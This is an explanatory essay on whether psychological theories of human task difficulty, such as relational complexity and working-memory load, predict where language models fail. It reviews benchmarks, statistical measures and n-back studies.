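# Can human difficulty models predict where AI systems will fail?

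## How a theory of human difficulty can be tested on an AI system

Human difficulty models are theories of what makes a task hard for people. Most come from cognitive psychology, and they derive the difficulty of an item (one question, puzzle or task) from features of its structure, such as how many things a solver must relate at once, how much they must hold in mind, and how many moves ahead they must look. Psychologists built these models to explain human errors and delays, but they might also help predict the failures of large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text how to continue a text. These programs now do work that people used to do. Users want to know beforehand where the programs will fail, and the obvious guide is how hard the work would be for a person.

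Human difficulty predicts where language models fail on chess puzzles fairly well. The website Lichess rates each puzzle as if it were a player that wins whenever a visitor fails to solve it, so a high rating means that people find the puzzle hard. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested a range of language models on puzzles rated from 400 to 2,800 and found that the models solved fewer of them as the rating rose. Every extra 200 points multiplied the odds of a correct solution (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 0.72 for puzzles of one or two moves and by 0.45 for puzzles of three to five moves.

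Human difficulty was a poor guide to model performance on two questions about coloured blocks. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) presented two opposite views of an object built from 10 to 15 unit cubes and asked how many cubes it had of each colour. People gave a fully correct answer 93.3% of the time, and the best of sixteen models did so 7.2% of the time. The models included GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer systems have overtaken, so the size of the gap may be out of date. When asked whether such an object had a column taller than a given height, people did worse than they had at counting, but the best model did better than people, scoring 90.0% (always giving the more common answer would have scored 77.0%). Someone who delegated the task people find easier would therefore have given the model the counting, which it did far worse.

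A theory of human difficulty may predict which tasks AI systems get wrong, or it may work only where people and AI systems happen to have trouble with the same thing. Which of these is true depends partly on where the difficulty value comes from and on what counts as a prediction.

### Where a difficulty value comes from

The simplest measure of human difficulty is the share of people who get an item wrong, but measuring it well takes many people. *The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) uses Dutch puzzles in which three clues point to a single word, such as *advocaat*, which can refer to a football coach, an egg liqueur or a lawyer. Three people answered each of the 200 test puzzles, so a puzzle's error rate can take only four values. The 43 puzzles that nobody solved all have the same error rate, however much they differ in difficulty. They do differ for machines. OpenAI's GPT-5.6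 Sol solved 88.8% of the whole set, so it must have solved at least 20 or so of those 43.

Completion time is a second measure of human difficulty. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested people on interactive CAPTCHAs, which websites use to tell people from programs. People solved 94.1% of them and took 33.1 seconds on average. Completion times still distinguish between items when nearly everyone solves them. But time also grows with a task's length, so copying a page takes longer than solving a short riddle even though it is easier.

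People can also estimate how hard an item is. This takes little effort, and a user deciding whether to hand a task over has nothing else to go on. But people's estimates of difficulty also reflect their opinions of who will attempt the task. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), people answered trivia questions in sets of twelve and guessed how many they and a partner had got right. Participants who received no feedback put a human partner 0.8 points above themselves and an AI partner 3.0 points above. Language models' estimates have not worked as a substitute for people's. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) asked several models, including GPT-4o, what percentage of American school students would solve each of a set of maths problems, and the correlation with the real percentages stayed between about −0.14 and 0.15.

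Finally, the difficulty value can come from the item itself. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, counted the carries in an addition and the letters in an anagram. They then surveyed people about how hard such items were and used the replies to convert each count into a score from 0 to 100, the percentage of failures that people expect from an average person. The addition 24427 + 7120 scores about 35 and the anagram "ngiotuq" (quoting) about 50.

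A measure of difficulty is a theory only if it is derived from the structure of the item. Error rates, response times and difficulty estimates are measurements, which require somebody to attempt or at least read the item and don't explain why it is hard. If people and a model both fail a question, the cause may be an obscure fact, an ambiguous wording, a mistake in the answer key or a long chain of inference, and the shared failure doesn't show which. Counting the carries in an addition problem is different because it assumes a cause. Many carries should make a sum hard because the solver has to keep each one in mind while working out the next digit. An experimenter can test this by adding carries while holding the number of digits fixed. If people then slow down but a model's accuracy doesn't change, the experimenter has learnt something about a limit that people have and the model lacks.

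Engineers often estimate difficulty from the errors of AI models instead. Using those errors to predict AI errors would be circular. Another problem, as *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) points out, is that a single model's errors mix the item's difficulty with the model's own weaknesses.

### What "predicts failure" can mean

The weakest claim to test is that accuracy falls as difficulty rises within one task, and this is often true. *MechReasoner* (2026), a test of qualitative physics, sorts the questions in each of its six task families into four bins by the complexity of the simulated mechanism. In every family, GPT-5.5 scored lower in the most complex bin than in the simplest, by 19.6 to 75.0 percentage points. But the bins are relative to each family, and the model's overall accuracy ranged from 79.7% in one family to 23.1% in another, so the decline within a family doesn't predict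 which families the model will do worst on. The complexity measure also comes from a simulator and has not been checked against human solvers, so it may not match what people find difficult.

A stronger claim is that items, or whole tasks, have the same order of difficulty for models as for people. The block-object results contradict this claim because the order of the tasks differed. Within the counting task, as expected, models gave fully correct answers less often as the number of colours they had to get right increased. On exam questions, the match between human and model difficulty tends to be weak. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) compared how hard questions were for human examinees with whether language models answered them correctly, and the best correlation on the American examination for physician assistants was 0.269. Part of the weakness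 comes from scoring answers only as right or wrong, since using the probability that a model assigned to the right option raised the best correlation to 0.386.

Users most want AI systems to be reliable on tasks that people find easy. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that can add 50-digit numbers but fails at "Add 3913 and 92". In the model families they tested, which end with GPT-4, accuracy fell as human difficulty rose, but no level of difficulty was free of errors. Current models still fail at some easy tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved 74.1% of the CAPTCHAs in *TuringSpace*. Under a stricter rule that credits a task only if the solver completes all three versions of it, the model scored 58.4% and people scored 84.8%.

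Memorable single failures are weaker evidence about a theory of human difficulty than they seem. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) opens by asking whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres from home. Several models recommended walking because the distance is short, even though the car has to be there to be washed. The paper's collection of 1,145 such trap questions was selected from questions that a strong model had failed, so the reported failure rates do not measure how often a model errs on easy questions in general.

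### Rank correlation, and how it can mislead

Rank correlation measures how well two orders match. One ranks the items by how often people fail them, ranks them again by how often the model fails them, and takes the difference *d* between the two ranks of each item. With *n* items and no ties, Spearman's coefficient is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)). It is 1 when the orders are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Here is an invented example with ten items, each of which many people and one model attempt many times:

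| Item | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's error rate (%) | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 75 | 90 |
| Model's error rate (%) | 60 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 95 |
| Rank for people | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Rank for the model | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

Item A's rank is off by five places and the ranks of items B to F are off by one place each, so the squared differences add up to 30 and the coefficient is 1 − 180/990, or 0.82. Most researchers would call that a strong match, but the model fails 60% of the time on an item that 99% of people get right. Even a coefficient of exactly 1 would not rule out frequent failures on easy items. Ranks don't show how often a model fails, so a model could fail item A 30% of the time and every other item more often, in the right order.

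Averaging also hides failures. Lesort and colleagues report correlations of −0.937 and −0.996 between the chess puzzles' ratings and solve rates, but they calculated them from averages over bands of 200 rating points, eight bands for the short puzzles and four for the long ones. The correlations therefore don't show how much puzzles vary within a band, which matters because a user faces individual puzzles. Length is also confounded with rating, since every puzzle of three or more moves in the set is rated above 2,000 and every shorter one below it.

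### Item response theory

Item response theory, a branch of the statistics of testing, replaces ranks with probabilities. In its common form

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(ability − difficulty)))

where ability belongs to the solver, difficulty to the item, and *a*, the discrimination, sets how steeply success depends on the gap between them. A solver whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. With *a* = 1, a solver one unit better succeeds 73% of the time and a solver two units better 88%; with *a* = 2, those figures become 88% and 98%. For multiple-choice questions a researcher can add a floor, since a solver who knows nothing still picks the right one of four options a quarter of the time. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fits language models' answers both with and without such a floor.

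Chess ratings use a curve of the same family, so the effect of a puzzle's rating on a model's odds of success can be compared with the effect the rating formula predicts. Under the standard formula, a player rated 200 points below the opposition has 0.316 times the odds of success of an evenly matched player. The language models' factors of 0.72 and 0.45 correspond to curves roughly 30% and 70% as steep. Puzzles that are harder for people are also harder for models, but less reliably so, especially among the short puzzles. Pooling models of very different strength may explain some of the difference in steepness.

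The theory gives each item a single difficulty that holds for every solver. Whether the same number can apply to both people and machines is in dispute, so it matters whose answers the researcher used to fit the curve. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) treated 192 language models as the test-takers on eight safety tests, so their difficulties describe only models. They also used person-fit, a by-product of the theory that measures how improbable a solver's whole pattern of answers is. A solver who fails easy items and passes hard ones gets a poor person-fit score even when the total looks ordinary. In human testing, a poor score can be a sign of cheating or carelessness. If the difficulties come from people's answers and the test-taker is a model, it may just mean that the human scale does not apply.

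### Error consistency

Often a researcher has only one answer per item from a person and one from a model, each right or wrong. For this case Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted Cohen's kappa, an old measure of agreement between raters, and called the result error consistency. It starts from the share of items on which both solvers are right or both are wrong. The trouble is that two good solvers agree on most items by luck. Take a person who is right 80% of the time and a model that is right 90% of the time. If their errors have nothing to do with each other, both are right on 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of items and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%, so they agree on 74%. Kappa counts only what goes beyond that:

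kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

On a test of 100 items, the person misses 20 and the model misses 10. If the person got all ten of the model's missed items right, kappa is −0.15. If the person also missed five of them, the two agree on 80 items and kappa is 0.06/0.26, or about 0.23. If the person also missed all ten, they agree on 90 items and kappa is 0.62. This is the highest kappa possible with these error counts, even though the person missed every item the model missed.

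So a gap in accuracy lowers kappa by itself. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes to such gaps at least part of the low values that earlier work had found between people and image-recognition networks. Geirhos and colleagues found that networks agreed with one another more than people agreed with one another, while agreement between networks and people on line drawings was close to chance. Five years later, *LAION-C* (2025) still measured kappas of only 0.15 to 0.45 between models and people on distorted images.

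### How a language model produces an answer

Theories of human difficulty start from the limits of the human mind, but a language model has different limits. It first splits the input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. It then writes its answer one token at a time by computing a probability for every possible next token, picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The pick is usually partly random, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. At each step, a mechanism called attention relates the input's tokens to one another however far apart they are, up to some maximum length. The model can therefore still access the beginning of a long sentence, which a listener would have to remember, although models use some parts of a long input less well than others. A model's size is its number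 of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Small models have a few billion parameters and the largest have trillions, and larger models generally get more items right.

A model does about the same amount of computation per token for a hard question as for an easy one, so it cannot do more for the hard one if it answers immediately. Developers therefore train models to write out intermediate steps, using "reasoning tokens", before they answer. Each step can build on the earlier ones, so a theory that predicts failure when a model answers immediately may no longer predict it when the same model writes out its reasoning first. Writing out the steps does not always make a difference, however. When the open models in the block experiment did so, their accuracy at counting the colours went from 0.7% to 1.0%.

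## Relational complexity: how many things must be related at once

Relational complexity is the number of independently varying things that a solver has to relate in a single mental step. The psychologist Graeme Halford and the computer scientists Wilson and Phillips proposed it as a general measure of what makes thinking hard in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity* (1998). They argued that adults can relate about four things at once, and that psychologists should define human reasoning capacity by that limit instead of by the number of items people can store. They accepted that expertise, memory and other factors also affect difficulty.

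The theory could be useful for predicting AI failures because it assigns a task a complexity score before anyone attempts it. But the score depends on the strategies people use to simplify the task, and a language model may use different ones.

### Counting what varies

A relation's complexity is the number of slots it has, one for each thing it relates. "The apple is ripe" has one slot (a unary relation) and "the cat is bigger than the mouse" has two (a binary relation). Addition is ternary because it links two numbers to their sum. A proportion, *a*/*b* = *c*/*d*, is quaternary because it links four numbers, any three of which fix the fourth.

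A slot counts toward relational complexity only if its content can change. Halford, Wilson and Phillips illustrate this in their reply to critics, *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective When Assessments Are Based on Actual Cognitive Processes*. A student who solves *x* + 4 = 7, *x* + 3 = 7, *x* + 4 = 8 and *x* + 3 = 8 has to relate three things that vary: the unknown, the number added to it and the total. In the set *x* + 1 = 7, *x* + 1 = 8, *x* + 1 = 5 and *x* + 1 = 6, the added number is always 1, so the complexity is two, although all eight equations have the same number of symbols.

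The things must also interact, so that the effect of one depends on the others. If money alone decides where you eat, you have to relate two things, money and the choice of restaurant. If money matters less on important occasions, you have to relate three things at once, and if hunger changes how much the occasion matters, four.

People reduce complexity in two ways, chunking and segmentation. Chunking means treating several things as one. A driver can read 60 km/h off a dial as a single number, but has to unpack it into speed, distance and time to work out how the speed changes if the distance doubles and the time halves. Segmentation means splitting a task into steps done one after another, as when people add long numbers column by column. Counting the peas in a box takes many steps, but none is demanding. Halford and colleagues therefore define a task's complexity as that of its hardest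 step, using the least demanding strategy available to people.

Some relations can't be segmented, meaning that they can't be split into simpler relations and joined again without producing false facts. For example, the facts that John played tennis at the school, John played soccer at the park, and Mark played soccer at the park can be split into a list of who played what and a list of what people played where. Joining the lists gives back exactly those three facts, so the complexity is two. But if Mark also played soccer at the school, the lists show that John played soccer and that people played soccer at the school, so joining them produces the false fact that John played soccer at the school. Splitting the facts into lists that share the person or the place, instead of the game, also produces false facts. A solver therefore has to keep person, game and place together, and the complexity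 is three.

Even when a task can be split, the solver has to work out how to split it. One example is the question "If five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow?" If Sunday is day 1 and *x* is tomorrow's number, the problem becomes *x* + 5 − 2 − 1 = 6, which anyone who has learnt school algebra can solve in a few easy steps (*x* is 4, so tomorrow is Wednesday). The reply attributes the difficulty of the worded version to planning, because the solver has to grasp the structure of the whole problem before breaking it up.

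### Transitive inference, step by step

From "A is over B" and "B is over C" it follows that A is over C. Each of these statements is binary, but drawing the conclusion takes a ternary step:

1. The solver reads "A is over B". In an order of three, B could be in the middle or at the bottom.
2. The solver reads "B is over C". Taken alone, this would allow B to be at the top or in the middle.
3. The solver combines the two. Only the middle position fits both statements, so the order is A, B, C. This step relates three things at once.
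4. The solver compares A with C. B no longer matters, so this step is binary again.

If the theory is right, mental effort should peak at step 3. Maybery, Bain and Halford tested this in 1986 by having adults say "beep" when they heard a tone while working on such problems, assuming that greater mental effort would slow their response. As Halford and colleagues report, people were slower when the tone came during the second premise, where they had to combine the two statements. This did not happen with pairs that had no name in common, such as "Tom is smarter than John, Peter is smarter than Stan". Combining the premises also took more effort than processing negative wordings like "not as tall as", which were the source of the difficulty according to earlier theories.

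The ternary step disappears if the solver can lay out the order externally. A child with blocks can put A on B and later add C underneath, without considering more than one relation in any decision. Complexity therefore depends on how someone does the task as well as on the task itself. A language model that writes "A, B" and then "A, B, C" in its reasoning tokens is doing much the same thing as the child.

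### The evidence for a limit near four

The number four comes partly from research on memory. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller estimated that people can handle about seven units of information at once, and later studies of recall and visual scanning lowered the estimate to about four. Halford and colleagues argue that a unit in memory is like a slot in a relation, since each can vary independently, and infer that people can relate about four things at once. They also asked 30 academics and graduate students for the most complex statistical interaction they could interpret with confidence. Ten said two-way, fourteen said three-way and six said four-way, but these self-assessments are weak evidence.

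Halford, Baker and colleagues measured this ability directly in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). They showed bar charts on everyday topics to 30 academics and graduate students who were used to reading such data, and asked them to choose the wording that matched each chart. A simple chart might show that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and that this preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. Each further variable changed the effect of the others. The researchers kept the number of bars and the amount of text as equal as they could, for example by comparing one three-way interaction with two separate two-way interactions. Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and participants did no better than chance on five-way interactions.

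The 1998 and 2005 papers count differently, however. The 1998 paper counts the outcome as one of the things being related, so a three-way interaction involves four things. By that count a four-way interaction involves five, but the 2005 paper treats it as a structure of four variables. This may be because the wording of the 2005 items encouraged people to treat the basic difference, such as the preference for fresh cakes, as a single thing. The experiment is better evidence for a limit near four than for an exact number.

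People who reach the limit may solve a simplified version of the task instead of giving up. The University of Queensland (2005), where Halford worked, warned in its announcement of the experiment that overloaded workers may make wrong decisions this way. The theory thus predicts that people will answer as if one of the variables did not matter, as well as how often they will make errors.

Experiments with sentences give similar results. In "The clown that the teacher that the actor liked watched laughed", a reader has five roles to fill and can settle hardly any of them before the end. In an experiment that Halford and colleagues describe, people called some sentences with four or five roles incomprehensible, but none with fewer. Sentences with five roles accounted for 88% of these judgments, and nearly all of those sentences had nested clauses, like the one about the clown. Sentences with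 the same number of roles were much easier when their clauses followed one another, as the theory predicts, because a reader can segment them.

The ability also seems to be similar across tasks. Hansell, Halford and colleagues (2015), in *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric*, gave 787 twins and siblings, mostly teenagers, three tests: understanding sentences, putting letters in order from premises, and filling in a grid where each symbol may appear only once per row and column. A single component accounted for 63.9% of the variation in scores and correlated at 0.65 with IQ. But generally able people would do well on all three tests even if there were no limit at four.

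### Objections to the theory

In a commentary printed with the 1998 article, the psychologist Juan Pascual-Leone objected that chunking and segmentation are loopholes. Whenever people manage a task that the theory says is too complex for them, a defender can say that they must have chunked or segmented it. The reply is that researchers have to establish how people do a task before they count its complexity, and that the theory predicted some effects before anyone observed them, such as in children's reasoning about a balance scale. This answers the objection for a task like transitive inference, which psychologists have studied for decades. It helps much less with a new task, or with a new kind of solver whose steps are unknown.

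Margaret Chalmers and Brendan McGonigle argued that people don't need to relate so many things at once, because they can work out an order through a series of two-way comparisons. On their reading of the theory, putting eight items in order would require an eight-way relation, which no adult could manage, yet seven-year-olds can apparently order eight items. Halford and colleagues answered that this confuses the total information in a task with the load of its hardest step. Suppose someone learns that A is greater than C and then that A is greater than B. The order could be ABC or ACB until a third premise, that B is greater than C, settles it. By continuing like this, a person can order eight items without relating more than three at once. Halford and colleagues also pointed out that pigeons can learn to make transitive choices through simple association, so a correct choice doesn't prove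 that the solver related anything.

Other critics thought that apparent capacity limits reflected a lack of knowledge. Halford and colleagues replied that complexity still had a large effect in their experiments after children had been trained to master every part of the procedure. They conceded more to Nelson Cowan, who suggested that the underlying limit might be speed. Perhaps people lose track of some items before they have dealt with the others. A language model can access its whole input again at each step, so it need not share such a limit.

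### The REL benchmark

*Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026) applies the central idea of Halford's theory to language models. It defines relational complexity as the smallest number of independent sources of variation that a solver must represent together to carry out a reasoning step. It distinguishes this from "operand complexity", the difficulty of working out each item to be related. The benchmark covers number grids, biology and chemistry. The models tested were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Newer models have since overtaken all three, so these scores may understate what current systems can do.

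The grids are numerical versions of Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people infer a rule from a pattern and fill in the missing cell. The models chose from eight answers, so guessing would score 12.5%. The first four tasks used *n*-by-*n* grids, and the other three used three-dimensional grids.

| Rule | Complexity according to REL | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All entries are the same | 1 | Almost perfect |
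| Each entry adds a fixed amount to the one before | 2 | Almost perfect |
| Every row has the same *n* values in a different order | *n* | About 12% for Claude and Gemini on 30 × 30 grids; GPT-5.2 fell by nearly 40% |
| The last entry in a row is the sum of the others, each with a plus or minus sign set by its column | *n* | On 9 × 9 grids, 21% for GPT-5.2 and chance for the others |
| Each entry is the sum of four earlier ones | 4 | 56–64% on small grids, 77–87% on large ones |
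| Each entry is the sum of five earlier ones | 5 | 41–50% on small grids, 53–64% on large ones |
| Each entry is the sum of its neighbours, keeping only the remainder after division by 7 | 6 | About 12% at every size |

When complexity stayed at four or five, the models did better on larger grids, which contain more examples of the rule, so more input did not in itself make the tasks harder.

The biology items are about homoplasy, in which separate lineages evolve the same feature independently. A model received a set of biological sequences and a family tree, and had to decide whether distantly related taxa (species or larger groups) shared a short stretch of sequence and, if so, list exactly which ones. REL measures complexity as the number of taxa in the answer. Averaged over the three models, accuracy fell from 35% with 4 taxa to 1% with 25. Other features made less difference. For example,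 lengthening the sequences from 500 to 900 characters raised accuracy only from 17.8% to 19.6%. In a statistical model with five such features, the number of taxa accounted for 24% of the explainable variance in Claude's results, 32% in Gemini's and 44% in GPT-5.2's. The next most important feature accounted for 7%, 17% and 6%, respectively.

In the first chemistry task, the models had to say whether all the molecules in a list were isomers, which have the same atoms joined in different ways. They scored 65.7% on average. In the second, they had to find the largest structure that a set of molecules has in common, and they scored 38.1%. In the third, they saw part of a family of isomers and had to supply the rest. They found 26.0% of the missing isomers.

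Giving the models more room to reason hardly helped. Raising the token limit from 4,096 to 16,384 increased accuracy by 2–3% on two of the grid tasks and changed it by an average of 0.4% in chemistry. REL takes this as a sign that the problem is relating many things rather than having too few steps. But a higher limit helps only if the model would have reached the lower one. Showing the models a solved example improved the chemistry scores by 3.4 to 6.6 points and left the order of the tasks unchanged.

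### Whether REL supports Halford's theory

These results are weaker evidence than they seem that a theory of human difficulty predicts AI failures, for several reasons. The most basic is that REL has no human scores for its items. People might fail on the same items, but they might also find the 30 × 30 grid with reordered rows merely tedious, since they can solve it by ticking off the values one at a time.

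REL also treats segmentation inconsistently. It gives the isomer question a complexity of two however many molecules there are, because a solver can check the molecules one at a time against a shared formula. But a solver can also add up a row one number at a time, and each step relates only the old total, the next number and the new total. Halford's theory would therefore give the addition a complexity of three at any length, just as it does when people put eight items in order, whereas REL gives it the complexity of the whole row. The steep fall in performance on row sums can't confirm the theory's prediction, because under the theory adding more numbers doesn't raise the complexity.

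Finding the rule is more likely to cause trouble, because the solver has to discover which columns carry a minus sign. In a 9 × 9 grid, eight columns have unknown signs, which allows 256 combinations. A 30 × 30 grid allows more than 500 million. The solver can use better methods than trying every combination, but the work still grows with the grid.

In the biology task, the scoring alone could produce the fall, because an answer counts as correct only if the whole list is right. Suppose a model identifies each taxon correctly 77% of the time, independently of the others, and never adds a wrong one. It would get 35% of the four-taxon lists right (0.77⁴) but only about 0.1% of the 25-taxon lists. The real models got 1% of the 25-taxon lists right, so their accuracy per taxon may not have fallen at all. The variance figures don't show whether it did, because the number of taxa is also the length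 of the list the model has to get right.

The chemistry tasks are hard to compare because each has its own scoring method. Even at face value, the largest gap in scores, 27.6 points, is between the first two tasks, which REL assigns the same relational complexity of two. REL attributes this gap to operand complexity, since finding a shared structure is harder than counting atoms. The second and third tasks do differ in relational complexity, and the gap between them is 12.1 points.

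The best evidence for an effect of relational complexity comes from comparing sums of four earlier entries with sums of five. The format and the kind of rule are the same, but the extra number lowered accuracy by roughly 15 points on small grids and more than 20 on large ones. Even this comparison is confounded, because a fifth number also means one more addition and a different set of possible rules to search.

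### Longer chains of relations

Two further studies tested models on tasks closer to transitive inference. In *Assessing the Relational Abilities of Large Language Models and Large Reasoning Models*, Raemaekers, Finn and De Houwer (2025) wrote 13,640 problems about made-up words. For example, if COR is the same as WUG and WUG is different from LOM, is COR the same as LOM? Most types of problem had one to five relevant premises. The researchers tested two Llama models from Meta, which answered immediately, and two open models from OpenAI, GPT OSS 20B and 120B, which are trained to reason before answering.

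The number of premises had no noticeable effect on problems about more and less or before and after, where all four models scored near the maximum throughout. On problems about same and different or same and opposite, the OpenAI models lost about ten percentage points as the number of premises grew, and the Llama models fell from perfect scores to chance. On problems about parts and wholes, accuracy dropped by up to 20% at three premises and then partly recovered.

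Raemaekers and colleagues suggest that more premises may mean higher relational complexity, but under Halford's definition they don't have to, because a solver can deal with them one at a time. The definition also gives no obvious reason why "opposite" should be harder than "more than". A simpler explanation is that in a chain of "more than" premises, the first word always outranks the last, however many come between. With "opposite", every premise reverses the relation, so the solver has to track whether the number of reversals is odd or even. A model that answers immediately can't write this down as it goes, which may be why the Llama models did so much worse, although the two pairs of models also differ in other ways.

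There are no human results for these problems. In an earlier and much smaller test of the same kind, adults scored between 80% and 90% on each of the four relations (same–different, same–opposite, more–less and before–after) and about 65% on analogies, which asked whether two pairs of words were related in the same way. Analogies were also the hardest type for three of the four models. The fourth, the smaller Llama model, did about equally badly on analogies and same–opposite problems. Some of the models' errors are debatable. If A is more than B and B is more than C, the two differences may not be equal, so it could be reasonable to answer that the relations are not the same.

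*Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno, 2026) tested models on a small world of six people who are one another's friends, enemies, parents and children. In one version of the task, the models had to identify "Amber's parent's friend", and in another they had to write the phrase as a formula, friend(parent(amber)). Complexity is the number of relations plus one. The average accuracy of five models, including GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, fell from 93.0% at complexity 3 to 82.4% at complexity 6.

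This measure of complexity counts steps. To find Amber's parent's friend, a solver looks up Amber's parent and then that person's friend, and each step relates only two people, however long the phrase is. A constant chance of error at every step would account for almost all of the decline in accuracy. If the models made an error on 3.6% of relations, their accuracy would be 93.0% with two relations, 89.7% with three, 86.5% with four and 83.4% with five. The measured figures are 93.0%, 88.2%, 86.0% and 82.4%. Evelo and colleagues note that longer phrases create more opportunities for mistakes.

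The study tested people only at complexity 3, so it doesn't show whether their accuracy falls at the same rate as the models'. But people and models had trouble with different versions of the task. People were right 82.8% of the time when they had to find the person and 71.1% when they had to write the formula. Across all levels of complexity, the models scored 79.8% on finding the person and 95.0% on writing the formula. Both versions use the same phrases and relations, so the number of relations can't explain why people did better on one and models on the other.

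### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair test would use relations that a solver can't split into simpler ones. It would vary how many variables interact while keeping the amount of input, the number of operations and the length of the answer the same. The 2005 bar-chart experiment is a good starting point, because it compares a three-way interaction with two separate two-way interactions that together use the same number of bars. Models and new human participants could answer the same items with the bar heights given as numbers, so that misreading a chart doesn't count as a failure to relate variables.

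Each model should answer both with and without reasoning tokens. If a model struggles because it has to relate many things at once, complexity should reduce its accuracy more when it must answer immediately and can't write down partial results. Including an answer option that ignores a single variable would make the wrong answers informative too, because Halford's theory predicts that overloaded people will favour it. If a model instead spread its errors evenly over the options, it would be failing for some other reason, even if its error rate matched people's.

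## Working-memory load in models that can reread their input

Working-memory load is the amount a solver must hold in mind and keep up to date from one step to the next, whereas relational complexity is the number of things it must relate in a single step. The psychologist Nelson Cowan estimated in 2001 that people can hold about four chunks at a time, where a chunk may be one letter or a whole familiar word. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people to repeat lists of digits, and they managed 6.88 digits on average. That fits Cowan's estimate if people grouped some of the digits, as they do with phone numbers.

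Language models can repeat much longer lists than people can, because attention gives them access to every digit in the input. All nine models that Wang and colleagues tested could repeat twenty digits, and in *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) six models repeated fifty almost without error. But many language models get worse on a standard working-memory test as the load rises, and they make the same kind of mistake as people. This suggests that load doesn't make tasks hard only by filling a limited store.

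### The n-back task

The test is called n-back. The solver sees letters one at a time and has to say whether each one matches the letter *n* places earlier. Here is a short example of 2-back:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | T | K | T | R | K | K | M |
| Letter two back | none | none | T | K | T | R | K |
| Correct answer | no match | no match | match | no match | no match | no match | no match |

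The Ks in positions 5 and 6 are both lures. The first matches the letter three places back instead of two, and the second matches the letter one place back. Someone who notices only that K came up recently will call both of them matches. To get them right, the solver has to know how far back each letter was, and that changes with every new letter. De Langis and colleagues put typical human accuracy at roughly 98% for 1-back, 91% for 2-back and 75% for 3-back.

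Accuracy can be misleading, though, because most letters don't match. If 8 letters out of 24 match, a solver who always answers "no match" scores 67%. Researchers therefore prefer a measure called *d*′ ("d-prime"), which compares the hit rate (the share of real matches that the solver calls matches) with the false-alarm rate (the share of non-matches that the solver calls matches):

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

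Here *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A solver with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a *d*′ of about 2, and one with 69% hits and 31% false alarms has a *d*′ of about 1. A solver who guesses has equal hit and false-alarm rates, which gives a *d*′ of 0.

### Did ChatGPT have a capacity of three?

Gong, Wan and Wang (2024), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, on the n-back task. They defined a model's capacity as the value of *n* at which *d*′ falls to about 1, which was around three for this model. People's performance also tends to drop at 3-back, and the paper suggested that memory in ChatGPT and in people might work in similar ways.

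The capacity estimate of three depends on the threshold chosen, and it can't be a limit on language models in general, because GPT-4 did far better on the same test. Asking GPT-3.5 to think step by step left its capacity for letters at about three, but the prompt required it to answer before explaining, so the explanation couldn't help with that letter.

Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, pointed out that a model can also fail by doing the wrong task. To see which task each model was doing, they had it name the letter it was comparing with the current one. On 2-back, Qwen 1.5 14B named the right letter only 9% of the time because it was doing 1-back instead, nearly always naming the letter one place back.

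GPT-3.5 and Gemma 2 27B named the right letter in a little over half of cases on 2-back. Such models tended to start with the right task and drift into an easier one. Gemma switched to 1-back about halfway through the sequence. When Hu and Lewis inserted 1-back answers among Gemma's earlier responses, it was more likely to continue with 1-back, so a few of its own mistakes may have been enough to start the drift.

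The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, named the right letter 99% of the time on 2-back and 93% on 3-back. On 10-back it scored 57%, or 72% when first given worked examples of all the easier versions. The capacity of three therefore seems to result at least partly from GPT-3.5 failing to keep to the task. But Llama seemed to be doing the right task, and its accuracy still fell gradually as *n* rose, even though every letter was still in its input.

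### Attending to the wrong letter or misusing the right one

This decline has two main explanations. According to the precision account, the model fails to single out the right position. Attention gives every earlier position a weight, and the weights add up to one. If the model can't clearly distinguish two places back from three, some of the weight goes to the neighbouring letter, and the model may compare the current letter with the wrong one. Gong and Zhang trained small models on the task and traced the limit to attention in this way in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models* (2024).

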